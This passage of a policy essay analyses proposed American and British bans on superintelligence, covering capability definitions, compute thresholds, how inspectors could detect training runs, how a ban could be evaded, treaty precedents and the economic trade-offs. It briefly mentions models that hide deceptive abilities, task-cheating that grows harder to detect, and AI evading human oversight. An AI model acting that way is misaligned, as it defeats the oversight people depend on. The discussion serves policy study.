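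Tarassenko recommended a scale from Google DeepMind that would help somewhat in defining a ban. Level 1 is equivalent to an unskilled human, and level 5 is a system that outperforms everybody. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is at level 5 in its one field, whereas Tarassenko put general systems at level 1 in January. A ban on general systems at level 5 would therefore not cover AlphaFold. But a regulator could confirm that a system had reached level 5 only after somebody had built it, which is what the ban is supposed to prevent.

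This is why the American and British bills also cover precursor abilities, which are likely to appear earlier. Some of those in the American bill are harder to test than others. To measure how much an AI helps people design weapons, evaluators can give one group of volunteers the AI and another group only a search engine, and compare their plans. Deception is harder to test, because a system that is good at it may hide the ability. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes research by the AI Security Institute on models that break the rules of their tasks. The research suggests that such cheating could become harder to detect as models improve. The American bill also covers systems that can modify their own functions, a phrase that a strict reader could apply to any program that rewrites its own settings.

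The draft British bill that ControlAI published is more detailed. Ministers would have to list four "precursor skills", each exercised with little human involvement: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Work designed to materially improve any of these would count as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence that could carry a life sentence. An improvement would be material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful. The draft would also outlaw AI research that AI systems carry out largely on their own.

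The hacking clause could affect general-purpose models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so systems with some hacking skill already exist. If a company's next general-purpose model was materially better at hacking, even as a side effect, a court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to develop it. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently, but a cautious company might stop improving its general models in Britain anyway. Some supporters of the bill would welcome that, though it would be a much wider ban than the bill's title suggests.

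A law can work even if its standards are vague. British courts decide whether driving was dangerous by asking what a competent and careful driver would have done, and the draft similarly relies on expert judgement. However, drivers can usually see the danger in advance, while developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, which is a serious difficulty when the penalty is life imprisonment.

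Before training starts, a regulator can know only how much computation the developer plans to use, which is a crude guide to danger. A large run may produce a harmless model, and a skilled team may need less computation than a less skilled one for the same result. Regulators could still require developers to report any run above a limit, so that evaluators can examine the resulting model. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give evaluators more to examine by requiring developers of the most advanced systems to disclose their training data, architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) before release. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt work on superintelligence and supports the bill.

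The problem of definition is therefore a better reason to redraft these bills than to oppose any ban. A legislator who found the capability tests too vague could instead propose a cap on computation, which would be blunt but clear. The cap would help only if inspectors could tell who was obeying it.

### How inspectors could find a large training run

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations, the threshold that Landes attributes to the American bill, takes 25 billion seconds of chip time, or about 2,900 chips for 100 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws about 4 megawatts. The other rows scale up this rough estimate.

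| Operations in the run | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW |

Inspectors would start with the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so a government could record each chip at the factory and track every later sale. Many developers rent their chips, so ControlAI's draft would require designated suppliers to keep a register of who uses their computing power, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.

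Governments can also look for the buildings. A site that draws 400 megawatts, more than a million British homes use on average, needs large substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Governments can also ask electricity companies about such sites. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill for a moratorium on data centers would require the Energy Department to publish a detailed report on each AI data center every quarter, and would let it inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check the figures.

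Inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for just from knowing where they are, because answering questions for millions of customers takes much the same equipment as training a new model. But in training, the chips usually exchange large amounts of data with one another throughout the run, whereas answering a customer takes a short burst of work from a small group of chips. Inspectors could look for this difference in network traffic and power consumption.

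Inspectors could also check a developer's own account of its work. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that any later change could be detected. The inspectors would then pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the computation on hardware they trusted, and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals and the inspectors repeated 60 of them, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one. They could do this inside the developer's building to protect its secrets. Engineers have yet to show that this works reliably between two governments that distrust each other.

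*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty meant to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation in a training run, track AI chips, check how their owners used them, and prohibit some kinds of research. According to the paper, the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but new capabilities or methods could weaken it.

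Markham's comparison with nuclear weapons looks wrong for the largest training runs. A modern centrifuge plant may need only about 100 kilowatts to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and Iran built a centrifuge plant inside a mountain. A training run of 10^27 operations on H100s would need thousands of times as much power and hundreds of thousands of chips, which al-Qaeda has no obvious way to buy.

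### What would escape

Smaller runs would be harder to detect. Four megawatts is ordinary for a data centre or a factory, so inspectors looking for a run of 10^25 operations would depend mostly on their count of the chips. If a country owned the equivalent of five million H100s and its records were wrong by 1%, the missing 50,000 chips could complete such a run in six days. A run of 10^27 would take them about 19 months, leaving much more time for defectors, spies or satellite images to reveal it. Inspections could therefore provide decent assurance about the largest runs but almost none about runs near the threshold.

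Algorithmic progress makes smaller training runs more dangerous. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about four and a half years. Researchers can find some of these methods with small experiments or on paper, which satellites will not detect. Developers could also start from an existing model instead of training a new one, or spread a run across many small sites, though slow connections would make it less efficient.

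A group could also get around a ban by stealing a model's weights. Training a model may take a huge data centre, but the finished weights fit on a few hard drives, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. This may be the best version of Markham's worry about terrorists, although it is a reason for tighter security at Western companies, whose models would presumably be worth stealing.

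So Tarassenko's claim that a moratorium would be unenforceable seems too strong for training runs as large as today's largest, though it may become true as training methods improve. If cheating gets easier every year, an official who doubts that a ban could be enforced has a reason to want one sooner, or at least to start registering chips now, because chips sold without a record are hard to trace years later. An official could also conclude that any ban would only delay superintelligence by a few years. Whether that delay would justify a ban depends on what researchers could learn about controlling superintelligence in the meantime.

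### Punishing companies and punishing countries

Enforcement against American or British companies is the easier part. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and all of them have offices, bank accounts and employees who might report a violation. Under ControlAI's draft, a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would normally order the model and the hardware behind it destroyed. The sponsors of the American bill, in their release, compare its 20-year prison terms to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

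Governments would also need a quick way to stop a dangerous system. Sobel's kill switch amendment would have required British data centres to install equipment for shutting AI systems down and to rehearse emergencies. Operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Mondaq objected that such a switch can work only with international agreement. This is partly right, because Britain could cut the power to a data centre on its own territory without such an agreement, but that would not affect a copy of the same system in Virginia.

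A worldwide ban would have to rely on a treaty, because no court can fine China. Supporters of a moratorium in the House of Lords cited three kinds of treaty.

Hunt's nuclear example was a de-escalation treaty from the 1980s, presumably the one Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. It is encouraging in one way, because two rivals with very little trust let each other's inspectors into their missile sites and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. But a country needs years to replace destroyed missiles, which gives the other side time to respond. Under a ban on superintelligence, the chips would probably survive because hospitals, banks and others would still use them for ordinary AI. A government that decided to cheat could redirect them within days. The missile treaty also left both countries with enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so neither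 risked everything by trusting the other. If Markham is right that the winner takes all, one successful violation of a ban on superintelligence could be decisive. The missile treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Hunt also cited, is a useful model for definitions. It covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and also lists specific chemicals and precursors for inspectors to monitor. ControlAI's draft likewise combines a broad definition with a list of precursors. The convention has 193 member states, so Hunt's figure of over 98% of countries is correct. It has been less successful at preventing cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but the convention's own investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. The comparison also fails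 on motive, because by the 1990s the great powers had little military use for chemical weapons and no hope of getting rich from them, whereas many governments expect both power and wealth from advanced AI.

Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, pointed to a different chemical weapons agreement that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested as a template. She called it the Geneva convention. If they meant the Geneva Protocol of 1925, it is a poor template, because it banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries develop and stockpile them. Clement-Jones's objection to regulating only the use of superintelligence would apply to a treaty modelled on it.

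He preferred the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and told the Lords that every country had signed it within two years. In fact, 46 countries signed it, and it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. This slower history makes it a better precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because it shows that a treaty can begin with the countries that matter most and add the rest later. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Sanders's data center bill would similarly block exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The first version of the protocol only required members to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and they agreed on a complete phase-out later.

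The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had two advantages that a ban on superintelligence would lack. First, manufacturers could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost, and some of them expected to profit from the change. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold might provide some of what people want from superintelligence, but they would not satisfy a government that wants to dominate its rivals. Second, other countries could detect violations by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was again producing a prohibited chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

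The treaties suggest that governments can benefit from a ban even if they enforce it imperfectly. The ozone layer began to recover despite cheating on the ozone treaty. Whether a superintelligence ban could tolerate that much cheating depends on whether one violation would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the Lords, only Markham's remark about a winner who takes all touched on this question.

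### "Only if everyone does it"

Many people who decline to support a ban say they would accept a halt if everyone else did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of ..." to slow down on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. These conditions can be sincere, since in a trust dilemma each side does best to stop only when the other does. They are also convenient, because as long as universal agreement looks remote, the speaker can support a halt without giving anything up.

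Markham's list of who counts as everyone included North Korea and al-Qaeda. Taken literally, his condition is impossible for any moratorium to meet, because a terrorist group cannot sign a treaty. He could reply that he objected only to a one-sided moratorium, but then the relevant question is who could build superintelligence if the West stopped. At present that is probably a small number of companies and governments with access to hundreds of thousands of chips, and anyone who wants the condition met has good reason to name them.

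Hassabis said that he would need to know that others had paused, so his condition depends partly on inspection. Anyone who sincerely holds that condition should want inspection to improve. Hassabis could offer one of his company's data centres for a trial of the methods described above, at some cost but without slowing its research much. Politicians can press for inspection agreements. Khanna has asked for one with China on basic inspections. Steinhauser, who did not endorse the Sanders and Casar bill, had called three weeks earlier for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, according to Roll Call. Their caution is hard to dismiss as an excuse because both are asking for what would satisfy the objection.

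Neville-Jones also does well by this standard. Her objection concerned one president, so it will no longer apply once that president leaves office, and the reports and audits she wanted from companies would supply some of the records a later moratorium would need.

The British government is harder to judge. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, and the AI Security Institute coordinates a network of ten members that works on how to measure advanced AI. Ministers could cite both as preparation for an agreement, though neither commits them to seeking one. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Stan reports that the MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham in September asked him to use the presidency to pursue a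 treaty and build "a coalition of the willing". He could do that without supporting Sobel's bill or stopping any British company before its rivals. If ministers spend the year saying that AI needs a global solution but never put one on the agenda, it will be fair to conclude that the lack of an agreement was not holding them back.

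## Expected economic growth

A worldwide ban would have an economic cost even if every country obeyed it. Companies are spending heavily on AI, and the American and British governments expect it to raise living standards. Some economic growth from AI has already occurred, mostly through spending on buildings and equipment, but the larger part is still a forecast. Either part can give legislators a reason to oppose a ban, separate from concerns about China or enforcement.

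### From data centres to pensions

Investment is easiest to notice when it happens in a legislator's own district. A data centre provides work for builders and electricians for a year or two and then pays local taxes, though it employs few people once it is running. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in January 2026 that the first four AI growth zones, where the government speeds up the building of data centres, would create more than 10,000 jobs and generate £100 billion of investment (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*). That is up to £10 million of investment for each job, so employment is a weak argument for the zones, though they may be useful in other ways.

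Share prices spread the boom to people who live far from any data centre. According to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, American consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, although total wages, after inflation, had risen by only 0.6% in a year. The article suggests that some people were drawing on savings, while richer households were mainly spending their gains from shares. A ban that reduced share prices could therefore hurt shops as well as builders. Pension funds own many of the same shares. Dina (2026), in *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups*, reported Kendall's pledge to change the law so that more institutional money goes into British technology firms. If that works, British savers will have more to lose from a ban.

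Governments also collect tax on the profits and wages. But they hope to gain most from raising productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, because it largely determines how fast living standards can rise in the long run.

A ban's economic costs would begin within months, and everyone would know who had voted for it, but nobody could point to any catastrophe it had prevented. This makes a ban harder to support, though some legislators feel pressure in the other direction from constituents angry about data centres.

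### How much American growth comes from AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's first estimate. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that investment in information processing equipment had risen at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. The second estimate, on 25 November, raised growth to 4.3%. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a post on a market blog, breaks down the 4.3% as follows.

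| Component | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.78 |
| Fixed investment | 2.10 |
| Inventories | 1.64 |
| Government | 0.97 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.21 |

None of these lines lists AI separately, yet the blog calls 65% a conservative estimate of AI's share of growth. At that share, AI would have had to add 2.8 of the 4.3 points, more than all fixed investment added.

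Imports make it harder to calculate how much investment adds to GDP. GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding exports to everything people, companies and governments in the country buy, then subtracting imports, because those purchases include foreign goods. If an American company buys $10 billion of servers and $8 billion of that pays for foreign parts, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $8 billion, and GDP rises by $2 billion.

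People who quote investment alone therefore count the output of foreign factories as American growth. The Russian newspaper Kommersant makes the opposite mistake. It reports an estimate by the analysis firm Eyler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter, and concludes that AI spending is holding growth back. But if companies had not bought the equipment, investment and inventories would have added about 1.5 points less to growth, and GDP would have been about the same.

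Freedom Bunker puts the contribution of business investment at a little over 2 percentage points. If all the imported AI equipment went into that investment, American production would account for a little more than half a point, including production unrelated to AI. That figure would be larger if some of the equipment went into inventories, and smaller after subtracting other imported machinery. The estimates for 2025 also differ. According to Barron's figures relayed by 余 in *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*, AI-related spending accounted for 37% of growth in the first nine months of that year, or about 0.8 points of the 2.1% growth rate. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts AI investment's contribution for the whole year at 0.4 points. The two may define AI differently, but the treatment of imports probably explains part of the gap.

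Even the smaller figures may overstate the lasting cost of a ban, because AI is taking workers and materials from other industries. The National Memo says that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. If AI investment stopped, other industries would take up some of those workers and materials, though probably after a slump.

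Legislators worry about even temporary slumps. RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) quotes Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, who expects American growth to become "increasingly reliant on a capex boom", or a boom in capital spending. Morningstar projects that AI capital spending will slow in 2027, when Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill. A ban at that point would end any investment boom still under way, or be blamed for a decline that had already begun.

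Whether the boom wins votes is less clear. Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* contrasted the growth figures with households' gloom and Trump's record-low approval ratings, less than a week before the midterm elections in which his party lost both chambers of Congress.

### The British government's case

The British government has made the growth argument in reply to a call for a moratorium. Baroness Lloyd ended the Lords debate of 29 January 2026 by saying the government was convinced that AI would be "a driver of national renewal", according to Hansard. She cited five growth zones and a sovereign AI unit that was investing over £500 million to help British start-ups. She also said that Britain's ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium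 call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) interprets this as how the government dismissed the moratorium.

Lloyd argued that Britain's resilience depends on being competitive, and that it matters who builds and influences the models. If she is right, ministers do not have to choose between growth and safety, and a moratorium would sacrifice both. Narayan (2026) made a similar point in February in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, saying that Britain had to get to "the front of the bus" before it could steer.

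A country with its own AI companies and experts will probably have more influence when governments write common standards. But that influence would not make a dangerous American system controllable, and £500 million is small compared with what the American companies spend.

Kendall's own account of history also weakens the case for building the most advanced systems in Britain. She argued in June that the countries that gain most from a new technology are those that adopt it most widely and deeply, not just those that invent it (Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). If so, Britain could get much of the growth by using AI well in its hospitals, offices and factories, and a ban on building superintelligence would still allow that.

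In February, the British minister Lord Leong promised to legislate where necessary, but "without stifling innovation", according to Hansard. Britain has had a new prime minister since July, and his government has changed the emphasis. In October, the AI minister, Narayan, was still complaining of too much "doomerism" in Westminster, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). But less than two weeks later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he called the safety of the public a "non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate wherever necessary.

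The chancellor, John Healey, promised "AI-enabled growth" when he announced his Budget package for AI. The package, described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), adds £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, and £120 million to the AI Security Institute's funding. A new laboratory for detecting biological threats will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the government's safety work therefore relies on companies that would have to stop their most advanced research under a ban.

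Burnham went further on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that AI could create good jobs and drive growth, but that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
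- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

None of these is a ban, but the first could work like one if governments made it a condition of building more capable systems. The AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A company that had to supply such evidence before building those systems could not do so today. Burnham has not proposed that condition, so although the government has largely dropped Lloyd's claim that leadership is the safest course, it has not accepted the restriction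 Lloyd was arguing against.

### How much risk growth is worth

Ministers who want both growth and safety seldom say how much danger the growth would justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to calculate this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He models an AI that raises consumption at a rate *g* for every year that society uses it, but has a probability *δ* each year of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that the growth and the risk arrive all at once, and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever.

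Society has to choose *T*. One more year gives everyone extra consumption if they survive, but it may cost them everything. The year is worth the risk as long as *δ* × *v*(*c*) is no larger than *g*, where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Formally, *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*), where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing from one extra unit. People value life more as they get richer, so society should stop when

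*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and that a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so their ratio, *v*, is now about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, with a 1% annual risk of extinction, then *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should keep using AI until *v* rises from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person consumes more. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if *γ* is 2, and an eighth as much if *γ* is 3.

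| *γ* | Years of using AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When *γ* is 1, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, *c*, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, to raise *v* by 4. When *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is only 11/7.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5. That is below 6, so society should stop at once in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration, but the formula shows that a small difference in risk can change the decision, which switches at about 1.7% a year.

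A second version of the model is closer to the decision about superintelligence. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. Society can take a single gamble that either kills everyone immediately or makes consumption grow much faster. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking for each growth outcome.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
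|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption is worth little more than ordinary growth when *γ* is 2 or more, because the wellbeing that consumption can bring has a ceiling. At a *γ* of 2, ordinary growth already delivers about 93% of the wellbeing people would have at that ceiling. Superintelligence could add only the remaining 7%, so nobody should accept a risk above 7% to get it. Medicine is different, because deaths from cancer and deaths from AI count equally in the model. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy to 200 years, and people might reasonably take a large risk for that.

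Jones finds a *γ* of 1 or less unappealing because it implies accepting any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Most work in economics uses a higher value. An official who accepted the 10% risk that Douthat put to Trump, and a *γ* of 2 or 3, could not justify superintelligence by growth alone and would have to expect it to save a great many lives. The case for accepting risk for the sake of growth is weakest in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, because extra consumption is worth more to people who have little.

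The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk. The result is also very sensitive to how much weight the future gets. With *γ* at 2, infinite consumption and half the death rate, increasing that weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the additional years of life then outweigh almost any danger. Officials should probably not rely on a result that varies so much.

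Spending on safety is another way to pursue the growth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that most of its scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight. For Britain that would be roughly £30 billion a year. The recent Budget provided another £500 million for measures including frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

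### What a ban would forfeit

Jones compares a world that uses advanced AI with one that does not. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence propose a different choice, because they expect less capable AI to continue and to keep adding to growth. Most of the examples that ministers give support this view. Kendall said in January that the health service was using AI to halve the time it takes to treat stroke patients and to diagnose prostate cancer sooner. Neither use requires a system that surpasses humans at most tasks.

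The economic cost also depends on which ban a country adopts. The American bill would probably put more growth at risk than Sobel's, at least at first, because it would pause advanced AI.

Opponents can reply that the most valuable systems lie on the path to superintelligence. A company would presumably pay much more for an AI that can run a research project than for one that summarises documents, and an AI that can run research projects could also help to build its successor. Jones's account of growth supports this. He expects growth to speed up when machines can produce new ideas, and he thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same circumstances in which it does most for living standards. So a ban might well mean giving up growth of 10% a year. The objection that a ban would prevent better stroke care, or the gains from wider use of existing software, is weaker.

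A ban on superintelligence could damage ordinary AI by discouraging investment. Suppose a data centre would cost $10 billion to build. Its owner expects to earn $8 billion from ordinary AI services, but sees a 10% chance that the work done there will lead to superintelligence and earn $40 billion instead. The expected revenue is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = $11.2 billion, so the owner builds it. Under a ban, the expected revenue would fall to $8 billion, and the owner would cancel the project, including the ordinary services. If those services were worth $11 billion, the project would go ahead despite the ban.

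Real AI companies could be in either position. Reuters reports that investors are focusing more on the rising cost of long-term AI projects with uncertain payoffs, which suggests that revenue from ordinary services does not yet clearly cover the cost. Existing data centres are less of a problem, because their owners could keep using them to serve customers.

If ordinary AI already made people much more productive, investors would need the prospect of superintelligence less. In 2026, the evidence of such gains is weaker than the evidence of spending on AI. In *Prepare or decline*, written after she left office as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) claims that Britain's stronger than expected growth already shows the results of AI adoption and investment in technology. She may be right, but growth figures alone cannot establish the cause.

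The American figures are similarly ambiguous. According to Reuters, employers were hiring only moderately while output grew quickly, so output per worker probably rose in the third quarter. Either useful AI or a burst of investment could have that effect. About a third of November's upward revision to growth came from a lower estimate of inflation. AI could still be useful even if the gains were weak. Jones cites research by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who note that growth may slow at first while companies reorganise around a new technology, as happened with electricity.

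Jones's second formula can be used to estimate roughly how much narrower AI affects the case for a ban. Suppose narrower AI could raise growth to 5% under a ban, while superintelligence would raise it to 10%. With *γ* at 2 and no change in the death rate, the highest acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to 1.7%, because people who already have fast growth gain less from making it faster.

Medicine matters much more. In the next table, superintelligence would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and *γ* is again 2.

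| What AI achieves under a ban | Highest acceptable risk from superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% |
| 5% growth | 27% |
| 5% growth and half of the fall in the death rate | 16% |
| 5% growth and all of the fall in the death rate | 1.5% |

The economic case against a ban is therefore strongest for someone who thinks only superintelligence can find the cures. AlphaFold is some evidence that a narrow system can help with medical research, but it has not come close to halving the death rate.

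Jones accepts that a temporary ban can be worthwhile if it gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer. In the same example, superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction if a company builds it now. If narrower AI achieved nothing during a ten-year delay, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut that risk to about 5%. If narrower AI brought 5% growth and half of the fall in the death rate during the delay, cutting the risk to about 8% would be enough.

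## Doubt that superintelligence is near

Some officials see no need for a ban because they doubt that anyone can build superintelligence, or that anyone will soon. They often treat three claims as one: that superintelligence is impossible, that it is a long way off, and that nobody knows enough about it to write a law. Each claim supports a different policy. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban would achieve nothing, but it would do no harm provided it banned nothing else. If it is far off, legislators can wait, as long as somebody will tell them when it gets close. If nobody knows when it will arrive, it could arrive soon, which is a reason to prepare.

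### Impossible, far off or unknown

Officials rarely say outright that superintelligence is impossible. The British government left the question open in its answer to Lord Hunt on 26 January 2026. In the exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduces, Hunt quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". Another peer asked about superintelligence's risks to the economy and the labour market. Baroness Lloyd replied that the path and pace of AI development were much debated, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*. But she also said that the AI Security Institute had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months, with further growth "almost certain".

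Her two statements are compatible, because growth could level off before it reaches superintelligence. But the uncertainty explains little about the government's delay in regulating companies that exist whether or not superintelligence is achievable. A Liberal Democrat peer reminded Lloyd that Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, and that 18 months later ministers had not even published a consultation.

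In Washington, the usual claim in 2025 was that AGI, and therefore superintelligence, was far off. That August David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics. He added that the models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives.

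After OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month, Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Krishnan was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

Sacks concluded more than his evidence supports. If companies are still overtaking one another, a take-off has probably not begun, but they would also be overtaking one another a year before it began. He allowed for this, writing that the situation "could change". Krishnan did not say what he meant by "imminent", which matters because one disappointing model is decent evidence against AGI within six months but very weak evidence against it within ten years.

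Dismissals of this kind are hard to find on the record in Congress. A speech in the Congressional Record uses the phrase "science fiction", but to warn that what people once saw as science fiction "could soon become a reality". At a House roundtable in April 2026, Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the participants in the AI race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told him, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to fund safety research seriously. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account of the meeting on the website of Rep. Dave Min, a Democrat, describes anxious members of both parties. Members who attend a roundtable on AI may be more worried than those who don't.

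### Experts, missed predictions and hype

Experts disagree widely about dates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap presumably comes from the wording. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 instead of 2047. An official may fairly conclude that such surveys are a poor guide, but their unreliability is no reason to prefer the later dates.

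Even some well-known sceptics expect AGI within the careers of today's legislators. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the methods behind current models will not lead to AGI, and he calls anyone who believes they are close to it "delusional". Yet in 2025 he estimated that AGI was about 8 to 15 years away (2033 to 2040), a shorter period than governments plan for with pensions and power stations.

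People who expect fast progress have made some predictions that failed. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The online essay *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* lists this among recent failed predictions. Amodei got the date wrong, partly because most companies do not change how they work in six months. His mistake is a reason to discount his later dates, though it is weaker evidence of what the models can do than of how quickly people adopt them.

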